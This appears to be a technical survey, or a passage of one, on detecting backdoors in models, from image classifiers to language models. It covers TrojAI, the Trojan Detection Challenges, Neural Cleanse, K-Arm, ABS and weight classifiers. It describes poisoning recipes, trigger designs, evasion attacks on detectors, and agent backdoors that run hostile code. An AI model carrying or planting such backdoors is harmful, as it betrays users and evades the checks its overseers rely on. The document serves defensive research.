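# Backdoor and Trojan Detection from Image Classifiers to Large Language Models

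## What a backdoor is and how detectors are tested

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that someone has deliberately put into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. The model works as expected on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Since about 2019, researchers have been building detectors, programs that score how likely a trained model is to contain a backdoor. They developed and tested many of these on small image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. People now most want to check large language models, which read and write text, and researchers disagree about how much of the earlier work applies to them.

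### A sticker and a phrase

The textbook image case is the stop sign in *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They started with a standard network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added altered pictures of stop signs to its training data, labeled "speed limit". Each picture had a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On pictures without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the same network trained on clean data, so a customer testing it on her own pictures would have had little reason to reject it. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign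 with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. "Speed limit" is the target, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Poisoning is putting doctored examples into the training data. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target, here 90.3%. A clean model is one into which nobody deliberately put a backdoor, but it can still misread signs, even systematically.

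Gu and colleagues defined the attacker's goal by two conditions. First, the backdoored model's accuracy on the customer's held-out data must reach the threshold *a*\* below which she would reject it. Second, for every input *x* that contains the trigger, the model must output *l*(*x*), a label chosen by the attacker that differs from the output of an honestly trained model. The rule *l* can assign every triggered input to one class, or it can change the labels of inputs from only one class, as with the stop signs. In an experiment on handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the corner made the network classify each digit as the next one up.

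For a chatbot, the trigger is usually a word or phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research program, describes a model that was further trained on questions and answers in which a set phrase in the question was paired with an altered answer. The model replied normally unless the question contained the phrase, in which case it answered correctly and then advertised a made-up product related to the question. It composed new advertisements that were not in its training data, so the target was a kind of reply rather than a particular string. A common idiom is harder to notice as a trigger than a few random words, but innocent users will sometimes type it, which seldom happens with random words.

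The attacker also does not have to insert anything. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency behind that program, gives the example of a classifier that uses fatigues to tell soldiers from civilians, with a backdoor that makes it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a trigger only has to be rare in normal use, or present only when the attacker wants it.

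Language models differ from image classifiers in two ways that matter for the rest of this report. First, they read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike shades of a pixel, tokens have no intermediate values. Second, language models generate open-ended text one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. A detector therefore can't go through their possible outputs one by one, as it could with a short list of classes.

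### Why the threat is current

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets). This weakens the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Even a small percentage would be an impractical amount of text for a model that learns from hundreds of billions of tokens, but the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The study trained 72 models from scratch. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger string, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed when only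 100 of these documents were used. Gibberish is a mild target, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The possible damage has also grown, because language models now work as agents that run commands on their users' machines. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model that developers share) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. An attacker who can alter a stored model may not need poisoning. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports on a method called Lazarus, which repurposes fewer than ten rarely active neurons without retraining. In one example, a change of date caused the agent to download and run hostile code during a routine task. Microsoft has not seen attackers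 use the method, and Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in the wild, so the evidence for the threat consists of demonstrations.

### Three jobs for a defender

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the inputs that reach a running model, or in the finished model. Searching for doctored examples, before or after training, requires access to the training data, which someone who downloads a model usually lacks. Monitoring inputs at run time can catch a trigger only when an attacker uses it. One such method, STRIP, superimposes other images on each incoming image and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, on the assumption that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture.

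The detectors covered here test a finished model for a backdoor before it is deployed. They work from the model itself, without access to the trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that their program focused on this task because organizations often get models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how those models were trained.

Detectors are given different amounts of information. In the usual setting, as *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the detector receives the model's weights and may also use some clean inputs of the kind the model normally handles. Often it can also learn from a collection of other models, each labelled "clean" or "backdoored". This is an unusual learning problem because each example is an entire neural network, which contains far more numbers than a picture does. Sometimes the detector also has the original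 model from which the suspect one derives. The original is nearly essential for detecting edits of the Lazarus kind, according to Microsoft's researchers, whom Pogorelec quotes as saying that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified ones.

### Scoring a detector

A detector's output is a number, and somebody still has to choose the threshold above which a model counts as suspect. The usual measure of quality, ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some authors write AUROC), avoids that choice. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector ranks six models like this:

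| Rank | Score | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.92 | backdoored |
| 2 | 0.75 | backdoored |
| 3 | 0.60 | clean |
| 4 | 0.40 | backdoored |
| 5 | 0.30 | clean |
| 6 | 0.10 | clean |

There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored model has the higher score in every pair except the one at ranks 3 and 4, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

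ROC-AUC depends only on the order in which a detector's scores rank the models. A detector that gave every backdoored model 0.51 and every clean one 0.50 would have a perfect ROC-AUC, though its user would have to know where to set the threshold. The government program at first used a stricter measure, cross-entropy, which treats the score as a probability and penalizes confident errors heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of being backdoored, the penalty is 2.3 (the negative natural logarithm of the 10% left for the correct answer). At 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9, although a user with a 50% threshold would reject the model either way. Reese and colleagues recount that teams spent much of their time calibrating probabilities and learned to clip extreme values, and that the organizers eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure.

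### The TrojAI program

That program is TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence. IARPA announced it in 2019, initially as a two-year effort, and began work in 2020. Four groups, led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International, received contracts to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and a public leaderboard that outside researchers could enter.

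TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own task and newly built models, about half of them backdoored. The organizers released some of each round's models with labels so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept others hidden. Teams sent their detectors to NIST as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran them on the hidden models without network access and posted the scores. This kept teams from inspecting the hidden models by hand. Teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, often enough to tune a detector to the hidden models by trial and error, so the organizers held back a further set to check for that.

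The first round, in June 2020, used 1,000 image classifiers for development and 100 for the hidden test. In the early image rounds, the makers pasted a foreground object such as a traffic sign onto a street scene and used a colored polygon as the trigger. Some later polygons worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the picture or in one color. The training data also included the polygon on other classes with correct labels, so the network could not just learn to recognize the polygon. Other triggers were color filters over the whole image, which left no patch to find.

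Later rounds covered text classifiers, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection. The organizers added language models in April 2024, with only a dozen models in the hidden test. Over the whole program they built 19,264 models, from networks of a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained the early image classifiers from random starting weights. That was too expensive for language models, so they planted every backdoor by further training an existing public model. They also gave teams fewer labeled examples over time, and in some late rounds provided only one clean model and one backdoored one.

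### The Trojan Detection Challenges

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, still used small image models. Its detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored, split equally among training, validation and testing. Each network classified handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. The trigger was either a patch of random pixels or a faint random pattern over the whole image, and it made the network assign every image to one target class. To make the backdoors hard to find, the organizers, Mazeika and colleagues, created each one by training a clean network further while penalizing it for becoming less like clean networks.

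In other tracks, entrants had to name the target class of a network they knew to be backdoored, or mark where in the image its trigger sat. In another, entrants built 200 backdoored digit classifiers, each with an attack success rate above 97%, that were meant to evade a set of standard detectors. The organizers then used one of the best methods from that track to make 1,000 new networks for a final round of detection. They left out language models because nobody had yet studied hard-to-detect backdoors in them. They thought this omission mattered little, since earlier work had shown detection methods for vision models transferring to text models.

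The 2023 edition used language models and set a different task. Entrants received a version of the open model Pythia, with either 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, in which the organizers had planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example: after the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." the model produced a command that tampers with a system file on a Linux computer. Entrants had the full list of targets, the triggers for 20 of them and the weights of the original model. They had to find triggers for the other 80, a form of trigger reconstruction, within two days of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

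*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores used in the 2023 contest. Recall measured how well entrants had recovered the planted triggers. For each trigger, the scoring program found the entrant's most similar guess, judged by shared sequences of words, and then averaged these similarities. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received the entrant's strings, whether or not those were the planted triggers. Entrants were ranked by the average of the two scores. They knew from the outset that their model was backdoored, and Straznickas and colleagues, whose team won one of the tracks, note that deciding whether a model has been corrupted was not a focus that year. The 2023 scores therefore cannot be compared directly with the ROC-AUC figures from TrojAI or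 the 2022 detection track, because they measure a different ability.

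## Reconstructing the trigger in an image classifier

Most detectors that reconstruct a trigger build on *Neural Cleanse*, a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It needs the trained classifier and a set of clean, correctly labeled images.

The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the attacker's target class. Making a clean classifier label every picture as a speed-limit sign normally requires changing a lot of each picture. If an attacker has trained the network to label any picture containing a small sticker as "speed limit", adding the sticker is enough. The smallest change that sends every image to the target class is therefore no larger than the attacker's trigger, a limit that doesn't apply to the other classes. A defender can measure the smallest change needed for each class and check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest.

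### A mask and a pattern for every class

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern, Δ, is a full-sized image that gives a color for every pixel. The mask, *m*, gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pattern shows through. Stamping the trigger onto an image *x* produces a new image, pixel by pixel:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. A real sticker would need only zeros and ones, but Wang and colleagues allow values in between so that the network's output changes smoothly with the mask and the pattern. An optimizer can then compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each number to make the suspected target more likely, and adjust the numbers in small, repeated steps.

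For a suspected target class *t*, the optimizer searches for the mask and pattern that minimize this sum over the clean images:

loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ · |*m*|

Here *f* is the network, and the loss (cross-entropy) is small when the network confidently assigns the stamped image to *t*. The second term penalizes the trigger's size, with |*m*| being the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger replaces. Without this penalty, the optimizer could cover the whole picture with a speed-limit sign. The weight λ sets how much a larger mask must lower the loss to be worth using. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during each search so that the network still assigned more than 99% of the clean images to *t* once stamped.

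The same mask and pattern must work on all the images at once, unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which is tailored to a single image. For a network with *N* classes, running the search once per class produces *N* candidate triggers, each with a mask size.

### Finding the odd one out

Some class will always have the smallest mask, in clean models too, so the detector needs a rule for what counts as abnormally small. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives these results:

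| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask size | 95 | 102 | 98 | 110 | 105 | 91 | 100 | 97 | 108 | 22 |
| Distance from the median | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 77 |

The median mask size is 99, halfway between 98 and 100. The median of the distances in the bottom row is 5. This median absolute deviation measures how widely the sizes typically spread. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 7.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median mask size divided by this scaled value. Class 10 has an index of 77 / 7.4, or about 10.4, far above the threshold of 2 that Wang and colleagues use. Class 4 has the next-highest index, about 1.5. An unusually large mask would not count as a sign of a backdoor, since it only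 means that the class is hard to reach.

Using medians matters because the suspicious value is part of the data. With the mean (92.8) and standard deviation (about 24), class 10 would lie only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, because its own small mask inflates the spread.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They backdoored four by poisoning the training data, using a white square in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. The other two came from the developers of Trojan Attack, an earlier attack, who had designed each trigger to strongly excite particular neurons and then retrained the network to respond to it. The table gives each trigger's size as the sum of its mask values.

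| Backdoored network | Classes | Layers | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 8 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 16 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 16 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 16 | 3,598 | 574 |

The smallest mask had an anomaly index above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every clean one. The method also identified the right target in all six cases, though it wrongly flagged 23 other faces in the YouTube network and one in Trojan Square. Using half of the test images instead of the training images gave the same separation between clean and backdoored networks. These results come from a very small sample with only two kinds of trigger.

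The reconstructed triggers all had attack success rates above 97.5%, but they didn't always match the attacker's triggers. In the four poisoned networks, they were in the same corner as the originals and looked roughly similar, with some pixels missing. In the two Trojan Attack networks, they were in a different part of the image and were far smaller than the originals. Wang and colleagues say such differences arise because a network doesn't learn the exact shape and color of its trigger, and because the size penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. They think Trojan Attack also disturbs neurons it doesn't target, which makes the network vulnerable to a wider range of patterns.

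Any small pattern that activates the backdoor is enough to detect it, but repair can require a closer match to the attacker's trigger. In the Trojan Square network, the researchers switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. That trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Briefly retraining the network on correctly labeled images that carried the reconstructed trigger worked much better, and reduced the original trigger's success rate to below 7% in all six networks.

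Searching for a trigger took an average of 14.6 seconds per class in the YouTube network, so a full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the 100 most promising and 100 random ones, which they used to estimate the normal spread.

### Cheaper searches and smaller triggers

Computation grows much faster with the number of classes if a trigger works on only one class of image, as with the stop signs in BadNets, because the detector has to try every pair of source and target classes. For 23 classes, that means 506 pairs, plus 23 searches for triggers that work on images of any class. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model in 15 hours. Neural Cleanse's early-stopping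 shortcut was fast enough but often dropped the true target, because its mask can start out larger than most others and shrink only later.

Their method, K-Arm, is named after the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible target, or source-target pair, is one "arm". K-Arm first runs a quick check to remove unlikely arms. Poisoning makes a network associate other classes' features with the target, so the target tends to score rather high even on clean images, and K-Arm drops classes that don't. It then gives each remaining arm two short rounds of optimization. After that it usually continues with the arm whose trigger is smallest or has been shrinking fastest, but 30% of the time it picks an arm at random, so an arm that starts slowly can still be chosen. On a set of 14 networks with 1,000 classes each, half of them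 backdoored, the check and the new schedule cut the average scan from about 61 hours to under four minutes and raised accuracy from 71% to 100%. However, Shen and colleagues reduced K-Arm's accuracy to 40% by training backdoored networks to suppress the high target scores that the check relies on. This also lowered the networks' own accuracy from 80% to 65.5%.

K-Arm also addresses a problem that faster searching cannot solve, which is that clean networks have small triggers too. If two traffic signs differ only in their central symbol, a few pixels of that symbol can make the network misclassify one sign as the other. A weakness like this that comes from ordinary training is called a natural trojan. Shen and colleagues observed that natural trojans between similar classes tend to work in both directions, while a planted backdoor usually makes only one direction easy. K-Arm therefore searches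 in both directions and favors pairs in which one is much easier than the other.

On development models from TrojAI, adding the two-way search to K-Arm with the quick check raised ROC-AUC from 0.76 to 0.89 in the second round, from 0.80 to 0.91 in the third, and from 0.79 to 0.89 in the fourth. In the first round, where running every arm was feasible, Neural Cleanse reached 0.73 and K-Arm 0.90. Shen and colleagues attribute part of that gap to Neural Cleanse optimizing clean classes so thoroughly that it finds many small natural triggers. These comparisons covered only polygon triggers and clean models.

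K-Arm bases its final decision on a fixed cutoff instead of comparing mask sizes across classes. It calls a TrojAI model backdoored if the smallest trigger it finds has a size below 300. For the networks with 1,000 classes, Shen and colleagues used 350. A fixed cutoff still works when many classes are targets, but choosing it requires models already known to be clean or backdoored.

Other work improved the optimizer. In 2022, Tao, Shen and colleagues traced many oversized triggers to the multiplication of mask and pattern in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. Because the effect of each depends on the other, the search easily gets stuck at a solution that small adjustments cannot improve, even though a much better one exists. The search also tends to leave faint changes all over the picture. Their method replaces the mask and pattern with two variables per pixel,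 one for brightening and one for darkening, and penalizes both in a way that drives most of them to zero.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Neural Cleanse had to change more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels to make a clean network classify pictures of one class as another, and it succeeded on 42% of new pictures on average. The new optimizer needed several hundred pixels and succeeded on 62%, in about half the time. Putting it into K-Arm raised accuracy on 300 TrojAI models by only 2 percentage points, from nearly 90%. Better optimization finds more of the small triggers that clean models already have, so it doesn't automatically make clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart. The gain was clearer on harder attacks. On one that slightly warps the whole image, Tao and colleagues' optimizer put all four backdoored models above the anomaly threshold, while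 Neural Cleanse put none above it.

### The TrojAI image rounds

The TrojAI program tested this family of methods on far more models. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes the first round's networks, which each used one of three standard architectures and sorted invented traffic signs into five classes. The polygon triggers covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign. Neither trigger size nor the share of training images that were poisoned had a clear effect on how hard a backdoor was to detect.

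The second round was more varied. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes networks with 5 to 25 classes, drawn from more than 20 architectures, and triggers that could affect one, two or all classes. Neural Cleanse needed over 30,000 seconds per model in this round, but the time limit was 600. The announcement *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) cites concerns about false positives in the second round's data as one reason for moving on. The third round kept the same design but added adversarial training, which tends to remove accidental weaknesses by training a network on images altered to fool it. K-Arm's two-way search still raised ROC-AUC by about 0.10 in rounds three and four, which suggests that plenty of natural trojans remained.

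Reese and colleagues report these ROC-AUC results for the three groups that used trigger reconstruction on the hidden models. The Purdue University group included the developers of K-Arm.

| Round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University Bloomington |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | 0.91 | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
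| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Purdue's results barely changed as the models became more varied. Indiana used the same general approach and got much weaker results, so the details of the search and the final decision mattered a great deal. Indiana's cross-entropy in August 2020 was 6.19, while a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would have scored 0.69. Indiana's detector must have given the wrong answer a high probability for a number of models.

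SRI's researchers developed a variant called TopoTrigger. It generates several different candidate triggers, favoring those that form a single connected piece, and passes their shape, color and effect to a classifier trained on models with known labels. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these models, so part of its strength came from having many examples of the organizers' own backdoors.

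To finish the first round, a team had to get its cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score for always answering "50%". The organizers then ran the successful detectors on models they had held back. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports ROC-AUC values from 0.89 to 0.97 for the four teams on those models, though two teams no longer met the cross-entropy target. Detection of small patches planted in traffic-sign classifiers therefore still worked on new models of the same kind.

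### What the method takes for granted

Wang and colleagues named generalization beyond vision as the first limitation of their work. They expected the basic intuition, that a target class is easier to reach than others, to hold elsewhere. The harder part, in their view, would be to describe how a trigger enters the input and to measure how vulnerable a given output is. Their own solution relies on five conditions:

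- The input is continuous. The optimizer changes pixels and mask values by tiny amounts, and every intermediate result is still a valid image, which is not possible with tokens.
- The possible targets form a short list. Neural Cleanse runs a search for each one, and a full scan of the larger face networks could take 17 days.
- There is one small, fixed trigger. On traffic signs the method failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, and a color filter covers all of it. When Wang and colleagues planted nine squares in different positions for the same target, a single run found only one of them.
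- Most classes are clean, so that the target stands out. With more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes as targets, the outlier test became unreliable, although the optimizer still reconstructed every trigger correctly.
- The trigger works on almost any input. If it works only on images from one class, the detector has to search pairs of classes. If it depends on some other property of the image, the defender doesn't know which clean images to use in the search.

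## Looking for the backdoor in neurons and weights

Neural Cleanse and K-Arm search for a trigger by changing input images and checking the network's output. A defender who has the model's files can also examine its neurons and weights. Traces in them could reveal a backdoor whose trigger is too large or too diffuse to reconstruct from pixels alone.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A neuron in a network computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing neurons one by one. The name stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the technique of applying a current to part of a brain and watching what happens.

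They reason that attackers usually poison training data by including many pictures twice, once unaltered with the correct label and once with the trigger and the target label. Only the trigger distinguishes the two copies, so the network learns it as a very strong feature of the target class, and one or a few neurons come to represent it. When the activation of such a "compromised" neuron falls within a certain range, the network outputs the target class, whatever else is in the picture.

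ABS can look for this effect without knowing the trigger. It runs the network on a clean picture and records every activation. It then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in the same layer at their recorded values, and computes the rest of the network for each value. This gives a curve for each class, showing how its score changes with that neuron's activation. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture and the score for "car" is 0.1. At an activation of about 70, the score jumps to 1.2 and the network classifies the picture as a car. If a trigger works on any picture, this jump should appear whichever picture ABS starts from, so ABS needs only one clean picture per class.

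Ordinary neurons can also raise a class's score, so ABS ranks neurons to filter out most of the ordinary ones. For each neuron and class, it measures how far the peak of the curve lies above the original score on pictures of other classes. It keeps the smallest rise, because a compromised neuron should raise the score on all of these pictures. It then ranks each neuron by the gap between the rises for its top two classes. A neuron that raises two classes by 9 and 8 probably represents a feature they share, and it ranks below one that raises its top class by 7 and the next by only 1.

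A high rank is still weak evidence, because ABS set the activation artificially and perhaps no real picture could produce it. ABS therefore tries to reconstruct a trigger for each of the ten highest-ranked neurons. As in Neural Cleanse, an optimizer adjusts a mask and a pattern, but here the goal is to raise the candidate neuron's activation while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged and keeping the mask small. This usually fails for an ordinary neuron, because the parts of a picture that activate it also activate other neurons. To find triggers that are color filters, ABS instead searches for a simple transformation of the whole picture. Finally, it applies the reconstructed trigger to pictures not used in the search and counts how many the network assigns to the target.

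### What ABS found

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. They trained most of these themselves, using patches, faint patterns over the whole image and two Instagram filters as triggers. The table shows how often the reconstructed triggers worked on the main groups of models.

| Task | Architectures | Highest rate in clean models | Rates in backdoored models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
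| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 60–80% | 90–100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 3 | 33–65% | 93–100% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1 | 20% | 90–100% |
| Finding signs in street scenes | 1 | 5% | 77–98% |

Backdoored and clean models separate well within each task, but the clean models that reached 80% had natural trojans. In some of them, ABS reconstructed something like a deer's antlers, which made the network classify other pictures as deer. Any single cutoff for all tasks would misclassify at least one model. The released code flags a model when a reconstructed trigger works more than 88% of the time, according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022). That rule would pass every clean model in the table but miss the backdoored one at 77%.

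The paper reports "detection rates" of 95% to 100% for ABS on patches and faint patterns. For Neural Cleanse on the small photographs and traffic signs, it reports 60% to 78% for most architectures with the full training set, and at most 33% with one picture per class. The two methods' rates measure different things. The Neural Cleanse figures are the share of backdoored models in which it found the true target, while the ABS figures are the average success rate of its reconstructed triggers, which would be high even if some clean models scored equally high. The patches also covered about 6% of the picture, a size at which Neural Cleanse already performed poorly.

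The difference in speed is easier to interpret. ABS scans neurons instead of classes, so having many classes slows it down much less. On the deepest traffic-sign network, it took 26 minutes, compared with 14 hours for Neural Cleanse. On a network that recognizes 2,622 faces, it took about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had still not finished after 96 hours.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public repository. A small reconstructed patch made one age classifier assign 88% of test pictures to the 25–32 age group, while no other age model exceeded 57%. Nobody knew whether someone had planted a backdoor in the classifier, but the researchers called it "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty".

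ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. This held in all the models Liu and colleagues studied, where ABS typically found between two and eight neurons, any one of which was enough. An attacker could try to spread the backdoor over many neurons that work only in combination. The researchers tested three such attacks, which penalized the network during training if individual neurons stood out. ABS still detected all of these models, but it had to check 40 candidates instead of ten. However, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) argues that a trigger spread across the picture can easily bypass the method. ABS can be extended to groups of neurons, but the number of possible groups grows so quickly that a detector would need a good way to guess which ones to try.

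### Learning from other models

ABS and Neural Cleanse each rely on an assumption about how a backdoor changes a network. A detector can also learn to distinguish clean from backdoored networks using examples. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, which introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection. The defender trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored "shadow models" for the same task as the suspect model, varying the trigger's shape, position, transparency and target across the backdoored ones. A small classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart.

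This classifier receives only the outputs that each shadow model produces for ten inputs, not the model's weights. The inputs start as random noise, and the optimizer adjusts them together with the classifier so that clean and backdoored models respond to them differently. To test a suspect model, the defender only has to run it on these ten inputs. The average ROC-AUC was 0.97 over nine tests with images, speech commands, electricity-meter readings and movie reviews. The shadow models did not have to be as accurate as the models under test. They classified 39% of small photographs correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test, because Xu and colleagues gave the defender only 2% of the original training data.

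Weight analysis applies the same idea to the parameters themselves. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the size of the weights reveals a backdoor, using TrojAI's image classifiers from September 2022. The average size of the weights distinguished backdoored models from clean ones no better than chance, although a backdoored network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. The paper also tested the size of each tensor, which is the block of weights that belongs to one part of a layer. A classifier given the size of each tensor separately was correct on about 64% of held-out models, so the weights did contain information about the backdoor.

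### The linear weight classifier

Huster and colleagues' own detector asks whether a weighted sum of a model's parameters can separate backdoored models from clean ones. It needs a collection of labeled models with the same architecture, and works as follows:

1. Flatten each model. The detector writes all its weights in a fixed order as one long list, so that position 5,000, say, refers to the same place in every network.
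2. Subtract a reference model and rescale. Most TrojAI models are further-trained copies of a public model. The detector subtracts the public model's weights, which leaves the changes made by the later training. It also uses the standard deviation of each tensor to put the tensors on a common scale.
3. Select tensors. The detector fits a separate classifier to each tensor, tests it on models left out of the fitting, and keeps the 25 tensors that work best. Without this step, a table of 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative tensor with only 64.
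4. Select weights. For each remaining position, the detector calculates the ROC-AUC from ranking the models by that one weight. It keeps the 1,000 positions whose values are farthest from 0.5 in either direction. A value of 0.1 is as useful as 0.9, since it means that a low weight indicates a backdoor.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the selected weights.

If *x* is the list of 1,000 selected numbers, the last step gives the probability that the model is backdoored as

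*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Here *w* contains a coefficient for each number and *b* is a constant. The fitted values minimize the cross-entropy on the labeled models plus a penalty on large coefficients. A network can have hundreds of millions of weights and the collection may contain only a few dozen models, so some weights will separate those models by chance. The only meaningful test is therefore how well the detector performs on models that weren't used to fit it.

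Subtracting the reference shifts every model by the same amount, so it cannot by itself make the groups easier to separate with a weighted sum. But it helped when combined with rescaling. Leaving it out reduced ROC-AUC on one set of object detectors from 0.96 to 0.90.

On the hidden models of the September 2022 image round, the full method scored 0.99, while the best competing entry scored 0.96. The method scored 1.00 on one set of game-playing agents and 0.89 on another. It also did well on some language tasks, but its performance was almost at chance on a more varied object-detection round. Huster and colleagues used the same procedure throughout, whereas rival teams generally tailored theirs to each round.

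### Why the order of neurons matters

Flattening assumes that the same position means the same thing in every model. For networks trained from random starting weights, this is false. Take a tiny network with one input *x* and two neurons in the middle, whose output is

2 · r(3*x*) + 5 · r(−*x*)

where r replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights into the middle neurons are (3, −1), and the weights out of them are (2, 5). Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, gives (−1, 3) and (5, 2). The output is the same for every *x*, but each position in the flattened list now holds a different number.

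The neurons in a layer of 100 can be arranged in about 10^158 orders, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them. A detector that compares the weight at position 5,000 across such models is therefore comparing unrelated connections. Models that start from the same trained model mostly avoid this problem, probably because further training preserves the roles their neurons already have.

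Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the numbers within each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the tiny network then become (−1, 3) and (2, 5). Each position in the list now refers to a rank, such as the largest weight or the median, regardless of the order of the neurons. Sorting keeps every value but no longer shows which neurons each weight connects.

The networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which the organizers trained from random weights, show how much this can matter. The TrojAI networks in the last three rows derive from public models.

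| Networks | ROC-AUC, unsorted | ROC-AUC, sorted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge: handwritten digits (MNIST), convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge: photographs in 10 classes, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: photographs in 100 classes, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI September 2022, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI September 2022, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
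| TrojAI September 2022, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

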